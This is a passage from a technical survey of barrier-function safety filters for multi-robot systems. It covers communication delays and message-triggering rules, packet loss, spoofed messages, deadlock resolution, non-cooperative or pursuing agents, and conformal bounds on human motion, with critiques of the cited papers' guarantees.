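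The QP must also have a solution at every step, which becomes harder to ensure the longer a neighbour is silent. The sphere's radius accelerates outwards at u_max, which is also the pursuer's maximum acceleration away from it. Once the gap to a sphere straight ahead has begun to shrink, only a new message can stop it from shrinking. In the simulations u_max was 1.5 m/s² and the top speed was 2 m/s, so after 1.3 seconds of silence the sphere was growing faster than any pursuer could fly.

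Finally, the idealized network delivers messages instantly, so the sphere shrinks to a point each time. With a known delay, it would shrink only to the radius for that delay, which is under 1 cm for 0.1 seconds at 1.5 m/s². A lost message is more serious. The receiver's sphere stays correct because it keeps growing from the last message received. But the sender restarts its own count as if the message had arrived, so it may not transmit again before the receiver's QP becomes infeasible.

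### When to transmit

The simplest rule is to transmit at regular intervals, whether or not anyone needs the message. Under event-triggered communication, an agent transmits when its own state has changed by more than a threshold since its last message. A drone following this rule sends many messages while flying fast through empty space, but none while hovering beside another drone.

Book and Bradley's preemptive rule depends on the neighbour's need instead. Each pursuer keeps track of what it last told each neighbour, so it can compute the sphere that the neighbour now has to avoid. It combines two risks, both between 0 and 1:

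ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ_k)(1 − ρ_u), with ρ_u = r/(r + d),

where d is the predicted distance between them. The uncertainty risk ρ_u is high when the sphere is large compared with that distance. The kinematic risk ρ_k rises when the two are close together, approaching each other or accelerating towards each other, with closeness counting most. The pursuer transmits when ρ reaches a threshold, 0.4 in the simulations, or after 5 seconds of silence. Book and Bradley chose 5 seconds from experience with real deployments, as the longest they would risk before noticing that a drone was lost.

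With their settings, two pursuers that hold a constant distance transmit at every step if they are less than 1.2 m apart. At 3 m they transmit about every 1.2 seconds, and at 10 m every 2.8 seconds. The 5-second limit applies only beyond about 30 m. These intervals are shorter when the pursuers are approaching each other.

Book and Bradley ran 100 simulated chases for each of three group sizes. The table shows how many messages each pursuer sent per second.

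| Rule | 8 pursuers | 12 pursuers | 16 pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every control step | 70.0 | 110.0 | 150.0 |
| Periodic, 5 Hz | 26.1 | 41.5 | 57.5 |
| Event-triggered | 11.1 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Periodic, 1 Hz | 6.7 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| Preemptive | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The preemptive rule needed 77.5% fewer messages than the periodic and event-triggered rules taken together, and 64.1% fewer than 1 Hz transmission, which used the fewest messages of the alternatives. No pursuers collided under any rule in the table, so the simulations show that preemptive messaging reduces communication but not that it is safer. Pursuers did collide in a further set of runs without messages, but the researchers had also switched off the safety constraints, so those runs don't show how the filter performs without messages.

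Book and Bradley expect the advantage to grow with the size of the group, but their figures suggest the opposite. When the number of pursuers went from 8 to 16, the preemptive rate rose 2.7 times and the other rates about 2.2 times. Crowding may explain this, because the number of targets fell from eight to four.

A drone that sends fewer messages must still keep its radio on to listen for its neighbours. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* lets agents disconnect as long as a bound on their estimation error stays below the safety limit. In a simulation of four linked water tanks, the agents were disconnected most of the time and the water levels stayed within their limits.

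Computing the bound is difficult because an agent without contact does not know which others are connected, and N agents allow about 2^N combinations, over a million for 20 agents. Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control*, reduce the number of calculations so that it grows in proportion to N. They also prove that agents cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. The proofs of both results assume linear dynamics. The protocol was tested on four simulated microgrids.

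In *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2026), two robot arms in a shared work cell need to communicate about collisions only when their tools are close together.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Cheng and colleagues use link weights that decrease as agents move apart, but a radio can lose a packet (a single unit of data) at any distance. If each packet is lost at random, no finite limit on the age of the latest received data is certain to hold, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic.

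Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, consider one machine and a remote controller. Measurements reach the controller after a fixed delay, and packets in both directions can be lost independently of one another. When a command is lost, the machine repeats the previous one. Their example is an electrical circuit with 7% of measurements and 10% of commands lost and a delay of three time steps. They proved that the circuit stays out of its unsafe region for 100 steps with at least 90% probability. In simulations the controller also worked with shorter delays, but with a four-step delay the circuit entered the unsafe region.

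A machine can do better than repeat an old command. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026), every packet contains commands for the next few steps, and a buffer on the machine uses them up in order until a new packet arrives. The buffer runs out of fresh commands only if h packets in a row are lost, where h is the number of commands in each packet. If each packet is lost with probability p, the probability of such a run within T steps is at most

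(T − h + 2)p^h.

With a 3% loss rate and 200 steps, the bound is 18% for two commands per packet and 0.5% for three.

The safety proof uses a function B that is low where the machine starts and high in the unsafe region, the reverse of the margin h used elsewhere. B starts at γ_a or less and is at least γ_b in the unsafe region. If it rises by no more than η per step on average, the probability of entering that region within T steps is at most

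(γ_a + ηT)/γ_b.

For a simulated oscillator with γ_a = 13.34, γ_b = 427.35 and η = 0.07, this gives 6.4% over 200 steps. In the three examples in the 2026 work, the guaranteed probability of safety was 90% to 93%. At least 99% of the 100,000 simulated runs of each example were safe, so the bound is conservative.

But the bound also grows with time. For the oscillator, it reaches 100% after about 5,900 steps and guarantees nothing from then on. A robot that receives 100 commands a second would reach that point in about a minute. Neither work covers random delays, only a fixed delay with random losses, and neither covers several agents that must avoid one another.

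For moving machines, the assumption most likely to fail is that packet losses are independent. At a 3% loss rate, three independent losses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 37,000. If a lorry or a steel rack blocks the signal, the second and third packets are likely to be lost along with the first, and the buffer calculation no longer applies. Only road measurements can show how often V2X radios lose packets and in what patterns.

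### Where to run the safety filter

Some robots leave planning to a remote computer, which has more computing power but receives their state late. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) examines whether the barrier condition belongs in the remote planner or in a filter on the robot. The planner can steer around an obstacle well in advance, while the filter has fresh measurements but accounts for only the next step.

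They calculate how large a disturbance each arrangement can tolerate per step. If the local filter tolerates a disturbance of Δ, the remote one tolerates Δ/G, less a further amount if part of the delay is unknown. G measures how much errors build up while the remote computer predicts across the delay. For a robot whose errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves, and a barrier condition that lets the margin halve at each step, G at the first step of the plan is 5.5 with a delay of three steps and 10 with a delay of six. The remote filter therefore tolerates less than a fifth as much disturbance as the local one with the shorter delay, and a tenth as much with the longer. It tolerates even less at later steps of the plan.

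In Beger and colleagues' combined design, a remote planner treats the barrier as a soft constraint and leaves some of the robot's acceleration unused, while a local filter enforces the barrier as a hard constraint. Safety then depends only on the local filter, which needs a permitted command at every step and a correct bound on the disturbances. How much acceleration the planner must leave unused is an open question.

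They tested the three arrangements on a simulated three-joint arm that had to pass two fixed obstacles. The planner ran 20 times a second, and each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Total delay | Safe runs, local filter | Safe runs, remote planner | Safe runs, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, all known | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 150 ms, up to 50 ms of it unknown | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 300 ms, all known | 96% | 72% | 100% |
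| 300 ms, up to 50 ms of it unknown | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The local filter was imperfect because the researchers left out the extra tightening that the theory prescribes for disturbances. It also intervened late. In the median run, the arm came within about 0.02 mm of the edge of the safe set, compared with 1 to 5 mm for the other two designs. Its movements were also roughly two to three times worse by the planner's own measure.

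The result agrees with the swarm simulations of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who fed predictions separately to the safety filter and to the layer that steers drones around congestion. With two gates and 50 drones, 35% of the drones collided without prediction. Feeding predictions only to the filter reduced this to 0.4%, while feeding them only to the steering layer made no difference. The steering layer uses only the average density of the crowd, which changes little in half a second, whereas the filter depends on the distance to each drone.

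A filter on the robot has fresh information only about what the robot itself can sense. Beger and colleagues used stationary obstacles. If the obstacle is instead another robot hidden behind a rack, its position still arrives by radio, so the local filter needs a reachable set as much as the remote one does.

### False and blocked messages

All these methods assume that a message, however old, was correct when the neighbour sent it. An attacker who fakes a position moves the centre of the reachable set, which may then no longer contain the real neighbour. Digital signatures let a receiver check which device sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. A signed timestamp also lets the receiver detect an old message that someone has recorded and resent. Signatures do not help if the sender's position sensor is faulty or spoofed.

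A receiver can use the reachable set to catch crude fakes. A new report should lie inside the sphere computed from the previous one, so with u_max = 5 m/s² and ten messages a second, the receiver can reject any position more than 2.5 cm, plus an allowance for sensor error, from the prediction. A patient attacker can pass this check by sending reports that describe a car accelerating at 5 m/s² while the real car holds its speed. After one second, the reported position is 2.5 m wrong.

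An attacker can block messages without faking any. The spheres then remain correct but keep growing, so the robots first slow down or turn away and may eventually have no permitted command. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can target a permanent connection at any time, which is one of their reasons for letting agents disconnect. However, sparse communication makes blocking harder to notice. If a message is due every second, a missing one is obvious almost at once, but under Book and Bradley's rule a neighbour that sees no risk may stay silent for up to 5 seconds.

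A robot can best check a message with its own sensors, by comparing the reported position with what they detect. At a blind crossing between racks, it cannot do this until the other robot comes into view.

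## Deadlock and conflicting constraints

A safety filter can leave a robot stuck in two ways. Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints at once, as with the warehouse robot caught between a person and a rack, and safety is at risk. In other cases more than one command satisfies them, but the one closest to the nominal command is to stand still, so the robot is safe but in deadlock.

### When no command satisfies every constraint

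In Wang and colleagues' method, a robot whose QP has no solution brakes at its limit until it stops, then stays stopped until the QP has a solution again.

Braking to a standstill can cause a collision even inside the ordinary safe set, because the pairwise barrier limits only the closing speed. Suppose a light robot drives ahead of a heavy one, both at 2 m/s, with D_s = 1 m. The light robot can brake at 2 m/s² and the heavy one at 0.5 m/s². Their closing speed is zero, so the barrier allows their centres to be just over 1 m apart. But if both brake fully, the light robot stops after 1 m and the heavy one needs 4 m, so they collide.

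The fallback therefore needs a more cautious barrier. A robot with speed v and acceleration limit α stops within v²/(2α), and it stays inside the circle that has this braking path as its diameter. The new barrier requires the circles of any two robots to be at least D_s apart, which keeps the robots apart whichever stops first. In the example, the robots would have to drive 5 m apart, although 4 m would be enough.

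Wang and colleagues also offer a relaxed certificate, which multiplies the permitted rate γh³ by a factor of at least 1. The QP chooses this factor, subject to a penalty in its objective. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the factor has no effect and the set stays forward invariant. In the earlier head-on example, with a closing speed of 3 m/s at a distance of 3 m, a factor of 2 reduces the braking required of the pair from 2 to 1 m/s². The relaxed certificate doesn't guarantee that the QP has a solution.

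In a simulation of two robots passing each other, the filter changed the nominal commands for a total of 4.5 seconds with the ordinary certificate, 2.9 seconds with the relaxed one and 5.4 seconds with the cautious one. The cautious certificate thus increased intervention time by 20% over the ordinary one. The robots kept their distance in all three runs. Wang and colleagues call the cautious certificate "feasible", but its QP can still lack a solution, in which case they guarantee that braking is safe.

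Their proof of this has a gap. It relies on a lemma about two robots that start braking at the same moment, but each robot solves its own QP, so one may brake while the other still has a solution. Suppose two identical robots with braking limits of 2 m/s² approach head-on at 1 m/s and 2 m/s, with exactly enough room for both to stop. The distance between them shrinks at 3 m/s, so their stopping distances must shrink at a combined 3 m/s. The certificate assigns half of this, 1.5 m/s, to each robot. Under full braking, a robot's stopping distance shrinks at its current speed, so the slower robot can manage only 1 m/s. Its QP has no solution, and it brakes fully. The faster robot meets its half by braking at three quarters of its limit. The combined rate is then only 2.5 m/s, so the robots no longer have enough room to stop, although they would have had enough if both had braked fully. One remedy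 would be for a robot that falls back on braking to signal its neighbours to brake too.

### Two robots meet head-on

The simplest deadlock needs only two robots on a line, each with its goal behind the other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse it for robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. The nominal controller drives each robot straight at its goal, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The barrier is h = D² − D_s², and with an equal split each robot may approach the other at no more than

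γ(D² − D_s²)/(4D).

With γ = 1 and D_s = 1 m, this cap is 0.67 m/s at a distance of 3 m, 0.38 m/s at 2 m and zero at 1 m. Neither the nominal command nor the filter's correction has a sideways component, so the robots do not go around each other. They slow down and stop 1 m apart. Grover and colleagues prove that this happens for any gains of the two nominal controllers, so raising one robot's gain does not get it past the other.

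At the standstill the correction cancels the nominal command. If a robot's nominal controller commands 2 m/s forwards, the filter adds 2 m/s backwards. The optimality conditions of the QP give the same picture for any number of robots. If û_i is the nominal command of robot i and p_i its position, then in deadlock

û_i + Σ λ_ij (p_i − p_j) = 0, with every λ_ij ≥ 0.

The first term acts like a force that pulls the robot towards its goal, and each term in the sum pushes it away from a neighbour. Only neighbours exactly D_s away can have a positive λ_ij, and at least one of them must, or the robot would move. Deadlock is therefore a balance of these forces on the edge of the safe set. The same researchers had already found this balance for robots controlled by bounded acceleration in Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*.

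The balance also explains why some deadlocks are harder to break than others. A single neighbour can only push along one line, so even a slight sideways pull frees the robot. In tests with wheeled robots, Grover and colleagues found that two robots got stuck only when they faced each other exactly, which was hard to arrange because of sensor noise. When three robots stand in a triangle, each D_s from the other two, the two pushes on a robot can balance any pull that points between its neighbours, a range of 60 degrees, so noise rarely breaks the deadlock. In the laboratory, three Khepera robots sent to opposite sides of a triangle got stuck, and someone had to free them by hand.

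The number of possible deadlocks grows quickly with the number of robots. Counting each robot as distinct, Grover and colleagues found 1 deadlocked arrangement for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. They prove that N robots have at least (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2 such arrangements when N is three or more, which is about two million for ten robots.

### Perturbations and traffic rules

The easiest remedy is to detect that the robots have stopped and nudge them in a random direction. This usually works for two robots, because they deadlock only when exactly aligned. But Grover and colleagues object that the filter that caused the deadlock may cause another when it resumes control, and that a nudge added after the filter can violate the safety constraints. Wang and colleagues add that robots nudged at random may still act against each other.

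Wang and colleagues therefore make every robot turn the same way. If a single constraint holds the robot back, they add a component to the left of its nominal command and solve the QP again, so the safety constraints still apply. If the robot is stuck between two constraints, they relax the left one and tighten the right one. In simulation, both measures made the stuck robots circle each other clockwise, as if each were yielding to traffic from its right.

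The proof shows only that a stuck robot receives a nonzero command, so the robots might get stuck again. They might also keep moving without arriving, a problem that Wang and colleagues call livelock and leave unsolved. The rule has no effect if the constraints leave a robot no spare room.

The remedy for a wedged robot, which multiplies γh³ by different factors on the left and right, also conflicts with the later analysis. Grover and colleagues show that h is zero in an exact deadlock, so the factors have no effect there. The remedy can work only while the robots are slightly farther apart than D_s, and it weakens as they approach that distance.

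### Swapping places

Grover and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps robots from falling back into deadlock after they escape it. The robots use the ordinary safety filter until their commands are almost zero while they are still away from their goals. They then rotate around their common centre, staying exactly the safety distance D_s apart, until they have swapped places. After that, their nominal controllers run without the filter. Grover and colleagues proved that, for two robots, the distance between them never shrinks during this last stage and both reach their goals.

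The algorithm worked in simulation and on Khepera IV robots. The two-robot hardware test started from a staged deadlock because the robots would not get stuck on their own. In the three-robot test, the robots did deadlock on their own, and the algorithm brought all three to their goals. Of the three-robot deadlocks, it handles only the triangle, the only one that occurred in these tests. It does not handle the case where one robot is stuck between two others that don't touch. The proof also covers only the robots in the deadlock, not a fourth robot that drives past during the last stage, when those robots have no filter.

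### Slowing down before a doorway

Robots that meet in a doorway have no room to circle each other. When two people approach a doorway, one usually slows down a little and lets the other go first, which prevents a deadlock. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule for robots. It defines a social mini-game as a situation in which the robots' preferred paths would make them collide for some period of time, as at a door or a corridor crossing.

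Suppose two robots of length l are both at a distance d from the doorway. The first must travel d + l to clear it while the second travels d, so it has to be faster by a factor of

1 + l/d.

A factor of 1.25 is enough at four robot lengths from the door, but a factor of 2 is needed at one length. Chandra and colleagues use 2 throughout, which is too little closer than one length from the door.

The robots detect a conflict from the angle between the line that joins them and their relative velocity. The angle is zero when two robots approach a crossing symmetrically and about 0.32 radians when one is twice as fast as the other. If the angle falls below 0.32 radians, the robots change to the nearest pair of speeds with a ratio of 2. For example, robots at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s would change to 1.16 and 0.58 m/s, and both would stay on their planned paths. If the speeds are exactly equal, a central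 auction program decides which robot goes first.

Chandra and colleagues combine the rule with MPC and barrier constraints. They tested it on model racing cars, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot, and report that robots got through doorways and crossings at the same rate as people. The rule does not resolve head-on meetings in a corridor too narrow for passing, where one robot has to back out.

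*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) applies the same speed rule to simulated quadrotors that detect obstacles as a point cloud, such as a lidar produces. Two quadrotors, each 0.2 m across, had to pass through a doorway 0.3 m wide or cross paths at right angles, with 50 runs of each scenario. With the speed rule, they reached their goals in every run. In the doorway scenario, they reached their goals after 9.1 and 11.7 seconds, and the second quadrotor went through the doorway at about 0.3 m/s, compared with 1.0 m/s for the first.

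Every alternative failed in every run. ORCA and a learned planner always led to collisions. MPC with barrier constraints always led to a collision at the doorway and a deadlock at the crossing. Results of 0 or 50 out of 50 suggest that the runs hardly differed, so the experiment is better evidence about two symmetrical situations than about reliability in general. The simulation also set no limits on speed or acceleration.

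Without its speed rule, LIVEPOINT had a collision in all 100 runs, even though the barrier constraint was still active. The constraint probably failed to prevent these collisions because it treats every detected point as stationary. The speed rule was therefore needed for safety as well as for liveness.

### Choosing in advance who yields

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, address both failures in one controller. They criticize braking fallbacks because these can cause deadlock. Their robots drive along straight corridors that meet in a conflict zone, and a central computer sets each robot's acceleration. The safety condition allows at most one robot at a time to be closer to the centre than the group's shortest stopping distance plus a fixed margin.

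One method adds a slack variable to the barrier condition so that the quadratic program (QP) always has a solution. The safety margin may then shrink faster than the condition normally permits. The slack has a proven finite bound, and the method enlarges the fixed margin to compensate, which keeps the robots inside the original safe set. Penalizing the slack more heavily reduces it, but some always remains because the robots' braking is limited.

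The method prevents deadlock through its cost function. A yielding matrix Q contains a number for each ordered pair of robots, and if q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, robot 1 tends to give way. Suppose q₁₂ is 0, q₂₁ is 0.2, the braking limit is 2 m/s², and yielding has the same weight in the cost function as following the nominal commands. If both robots intended to hold their speed, robot 1 would brake at 0.22 m/s² and robot 2 would accelerate at 0.22 m/s² before any safety constraint became active, whereas an ordinary safety filter would not yet change either command.

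The same cost can restart robots that have all stopped. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at a standstill the robots' accelerations have no immediate effect on the barrier, and the QP's solution depends only on the cost. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on Q and the nominal controller under which the robots cannot all stay stopped. In simulation, the robots followed the assigned preferences and kept coordinating when one failed.

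### What each robot has to know

The methods differ in the information they require and in how many robots their proofs cover.

| Method | Information about the others | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left, Wang and colleagues | Positions, velocities, acceleration limits | A stuck robot gets a nonzero command, in groups of any size |
| Swapping places, Grover and colleagues | Positions and goals | Two robots reach their goals; three do from a triangle |
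| Speed rule, Chandra and colleagues | Positions and velocities, plus bids in a tie | Two robots avoid deadlock |
| Yielding matrix, Rostomyan and colleagues | Every robot's position and speed, in one computer | Any number of identical robots in straight corridors avoid deadlock |

Robots that swap places need to know each other's goals because they stop rotating when the line between them points the same way as the line between their goals. Sensors cannot measure a goal, so in practice the robots must send each other their goals. Grover and colleagues leave groups of four or more to future work. Chandra and colleagues apply their rule to three robots with speeds in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, but they found these values by trial rather than deriving them.

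Only the centralized method rules out deadlock for larger groups, and it does so by fixing the robots' paths and collecting all their states. That may suit a warehouse, where a central traffic manager often has this information already, but it does not help driverless taxis from rival companies that meet on a narrow street.

All four methods also require the other robots to follow the same rule. Chandra and colleagues drop this assumption for people, who might not change their speed, and have the robot make the whole adjustment. A robot moving at 0.9 m/s that meets a person walking at 1.0 m/s would slow to 0.5 m/s. If the person also sped up, slowing to 0.58 m/s would be enough.

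## Neighbours that do not follow the agreed rule

In the head-on example, two robots 3 m apart drive towards each other at 1.5 m/s each. Each can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², and their centres must stay at least 1 m apart. The spare 2 m is enough if both brake fully, but not if one keeps its speed. The other then has to stop and reach 1.5 m/s in reverse before the distance stops shrinking, and by then they are only 0.75 m apart.

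A robot that cannot count on its neighbour to do its share of the braking has to assume something else about how the neighbour will behave. The table shows how much room the robot needs under each of four assumptions in this example, if both robots have a top speed of 2.5 m/s and stay on the same line.

| Assumption about the other robot | Distance used up | Smallest safe starting distance |
|---|---|---|
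| It brakes as hard as it can | 1.125 m | 2.1 m |
| It keeps its velocity | 2.25 m | 3.25 m |
| It speeds up by at most 0.5 m/s² | 3 m | 4 m |
| It speeds up at its limit of 2 m/s² | 3.75 m | 4.75 m |

The last figure is finite only because the two top speeds are equal. A faster pursuer would eventually catch a robot fleeing in a straight line, whatever the starting distance. Caution also slows progress, as Kim and colleagues showed in simulations of crowded settings.

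### The same rule without messages

Robots of different makes in one factory may all try to avoid collisions but have no common radio protocol. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) compares several barrier policies for this case. In each simulation, five agents using the same policy drove between random points in a circular enclosure. The simulations tested each policy from the same 100 starting arrangements.

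Under one policy, each agent takes full responsibility for satisfying every constraint and assumes that the others keep their velocity. This can fail with only two agents, even though it seems cautious. Suppose the barrier condition currently allows the closing speed to increase at up to 1 m/s². Each agent uses the whole allowance, so the closing speed increases at 2 m/s². In the published example, the two agents collide while both are speeding up.

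Giving each agent half of the constraint solves that problem, but an agent whose QP has no solution cannot satisfy its half. In another example, two agents pass a third that is standing between them. The middle agent has no permitted command, so it falls back to braking, which has no effect because it is already at rest. The other two still have solutions, but these rely on the middle agent satisfying its half, so both collide with it.

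In the remaining two policies, each agent solves a QP for the whole group and applies its own part of the solution. It does not know the others' preferred accelerations, so it sets them to zero. The simpler version, CCS2, adjusts the constraints in a way that keeps two agents safe but does not always keep larger groups safe. The predictor-corrector version also measures what each neighbour actually did, and treats the difference between that and what it had calculated for the neighbour as a known disturbance at the next step. If a neighbour does nothing, the agent soon takes over that neighbour's share. Santillo and Jankovic had proved this earlier for two agents, with an error proportional to the time step.

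| Policy | Mean time until all arrived | Runs that got stuck | Runs in which a QP had no solution | Lowest h in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central QP, with communication | 13.0 s | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Full responsibility | 17.4 s | 3 | 27 | −2.84 |
| Half share | 17.3 s | 4 | 32 | −1.53 |
| CCS2 | 14.6 s | 4 | 0 | −1.35 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.8 s | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

The mean times exclude runs that got stuck. The three policies that compute every agent's commands always have a solution when commands are unlimited, because braking every agent in proportion to its velocity satisfies all the pairwise constraints at once.

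The researchers then repeated the runs with a safety margin based on each policy's worst violation. The margin prevented collisions in all but one run, although the fully responsible agents got stuck in 11 runs, up from 3.

The predictor-corrector policy performs nearly as well as central control without any communication between agents. However, it needs the neighbours' accelerations, which each agent must estimate from their measured velocities, and nobody has proved it safe for more than two agents. All five agents in the trials followed this policy, so the results show how much worse agents do without communication, but not what happens when one of them does not give way.

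### Agents that nobody controls

*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* deals with groups in which some agents, such as pedestrians, follow no rule, so the controlled robots have to compensate for them. Each robot runs a small simulation of every agent and keeps correcting it towards its neighbours' estimates. A robot that can detect the pedestrian also corrects its estimate towards the measured position. In a connected group, one such robot is enough to supply the others with estimates.

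These estimates lag behind a person who moves unpredictably, so inserting them directly into h would be unsafe. Robot i instead uses

ĥ_i = h(estimated states) − ϑ_i,

and continuously adjusts the correction ϑ_i so that

0 < h − ĥ_i < ρ_i(t).

The reconstructed margin ĥ_i is then always a little smaller than the true margin h, so h stays positive if at least one robot keeps its ĥ_i nonnegative. The tolerance ρ_i shrinks over time. In the simulation, it starts at 1, falls to 0.46 after one second and approaches 0.15.

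However, the robot needs the current value of h to adjust ϑ_i. For a constraint between two agents, a distance sensor can supply this value. If the constraint involves a pedestrian the robot cannot detect, another robot must send the value, and the theory assumes it arrives without delay.

The theorem states that the safe set is forward invariant as long as the uncontrolled agent's speed has some limit, which the designer need not know. But the proof assumes that every robot's QP has a solution, and whether one exists depends on how fast that agent can move. The simulated robots could drive at no more than 0.22 m/s. If a person walked straight at one of them at 1.5 m/s, no command to the robot could keep them apart, however accurate the estimate.

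The only test was one simulated run with four robots and three obstacles. The uncontrolled robot drove to its own goal under the same speed limit as the others, and a controlled robot had to stay within 1.25 m of it without touching it. All the constraints held. The uncontrolled robot was not trying to cause a collision, and the estimates were exact at the start.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Toward model-free safety-critical control with humans in the loop*, use measurements instead of a model of the other driver. An automated car compares each neighbour's measured motion with a rough internal model. Its QP allows for any discrepancy up to a chosen bound, and the car solves the QP again as soon as the discrepancy reaches it. Xiao and colleagues apply the method to merging traffic and to lane changes among human drivers. The car's sensors must measure the neighbours' states and their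 rates of change to a known accuracy, and the method assumes a safe command exists.

### A neighbour that tries to collide

The most cautious assumption is that the neighbour is actively trying to hit the agent. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, build a barrier on it. Their margin is a time:

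h = τ* − τ_c.

Here τ* is the earliest moment at which the neighbour could cause a collision if the agent held its present velocity, and τ_c is the reaction time that the designer wants to preserve. If a separation of 1 m counts as a collision, τ* is 0.56 seconds for the two robots at the start of this section, whereas they would collide after 0.67 seconds if both kept their velocity. Two robots standing still 3 m apart would never collide at constant velocity, but τ* is about 1.4 seconds because one of them could attack.

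The barrier condition must then hold for the neighbour's most harmful command:

(part of dh/dt due to the agent) + (lowest possible part due to the neighbour) ≥ −α(h).

A further term allows for disturbances such as wind. Because τ* depends on the agent's velocity, the agent's acceleration appears directly in dh/dt, so the designer does not have to apply the condition twice, as they would with a distance. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove that an agent that always satisfies this condition stays in the safe set, whatever the pursuer does within its limits. They do not establish when a command that satisfies the condition exists.

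The theorem's guarantee does not cover the controller they tested. Computing τ* exactly means searching through everything the pursuer could do, which takes too long in flight, so they assume one pursuit strategy. A pursuer with a different strategy might arrive sooner. A neural network then approximates the resulting time, with an average error of less than 1.5 seconds when the true time is below 30 seconds. Because the network can overestimate the time, the guarantee does not hold even against the assumed strategy. Training the network never to overestimate would restore the guarantee against that strategy.

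In the simulations, eight aircraft flew between waypoints on a sphere with a radius of 3.75 km, first without pursuers and then with three. Two aircraft counted as colliding when they came within 200 m of each other. The slower pursuers had 0.9 times the top speed of the aircraft they chased, and the faster ones had 1.5 times. Each simulation covered almost 14 hours of flight. The last two columns show how many waypoints each aircraft reached per 100 seconds. Without a filter, that number was always 2.19.

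| Pursuers | Collisions per 100 s, no filter | Distance barrier | Time barrier | Waypoints, distance barrier | Waypoints, time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Slower | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| Faster | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 | 0.66 | 1.27 |

The time barrier halves the rate of collisions with faster pursuers, but one still occurs about every 40 seconds. It helps less when the aircraft fly in formation. There, faster pursuers caused 4.67 collisions per 100 seconds with the time barrier and 5.14 with the distance barrier. Slower pursuers caused a few collisions with the time barrier and none with the distance barrier. Some collisions occur even without pursuers. The time barrier therefore reduces risk in these tests, but the theorem rules out collisions only where a safe command always exists.

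### Statistical bounds on human motion

Most people near a robot are neither cooperating with it nor working against it. A robot can predict where they will walk, but it also needs an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be. Conformal prediction calculates this estimate from recorded prediction errors.

Suppose the robot's software has predicted the paths of 99 recorded people, and an engineer notes each person's prediction error, the largest distance between their predicted and actual positions. If the next person comes from the same population and behaves in the same way, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the recorded errors. It therefore has a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 0.6 m, a robot that must stay 1 m from people plans to stay 1.6 m from the predicted path. With N recordings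 and a permitted failure probability α, the engineer ranks the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method works with any predictor, since a poor one only makes the margin larger. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds such margins into MPC and tests them in simulations of a mobile robot and a self-driving car. It adds up the failure probabilities across time steps, which may make the margins larger than necessary.

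The bound holds on average across encounters but may fail much more often for certain people. It could cover nearly everyone who walks steadily but hardly anyone who suddenly runs. If a robot meets 200 people a day, a 90% bound allows about 20 of them to leave their predicted region, although most would not collide with the robot. A stricter bound needs more data, with at least 999 recordings for 99.9% and almost a million for a failure rate of one in a million.

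Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues apply a related technique to the barrier condition itself in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026). They calculate how far the condition's predicted value tends to be from its true value, and require the predicted value to exceed a margin λ instead of zero. A small neural network changes λ with the situation, so the robot keeps more distance when a person's next move is hard to predict.

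They tested this among simulated pedestrians, whose behaviour came from a model trained on recordings of real crowds. Each figure is an average over 100 runs in each of five scenarios.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter that ignores prediction errors | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

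The theoretical guarantee is less clear than the improvement. According to the theorem, the next step is safe with probability 1 − γ if the robot adds at least a/γ to λ, where a is the average error that the margin may leave uncovered. The experiments used a = 0.01, so a 99% guarantee would require an extra margin of 1. Gonzales and colleagues instead use γ = 0.99 with this value, so their theorem guarantees safety with only 1% probability. Even if each step were independently safe with 99% probability, a run of 80 steps would have a 55% chance of at least one violation. In the crowd tests, the adaptive method had a violation rate of 53%, though most violations involved no contact.

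### When people react to the robot

Conformal prediction relies on people behaving as they did in the recordings. The recordings of real crowds did not include any robots, and people may walk differently when one approaches. Adding a new margin also changes how the robot drives, and once people respond to that change, the recorded errors no longer apply.

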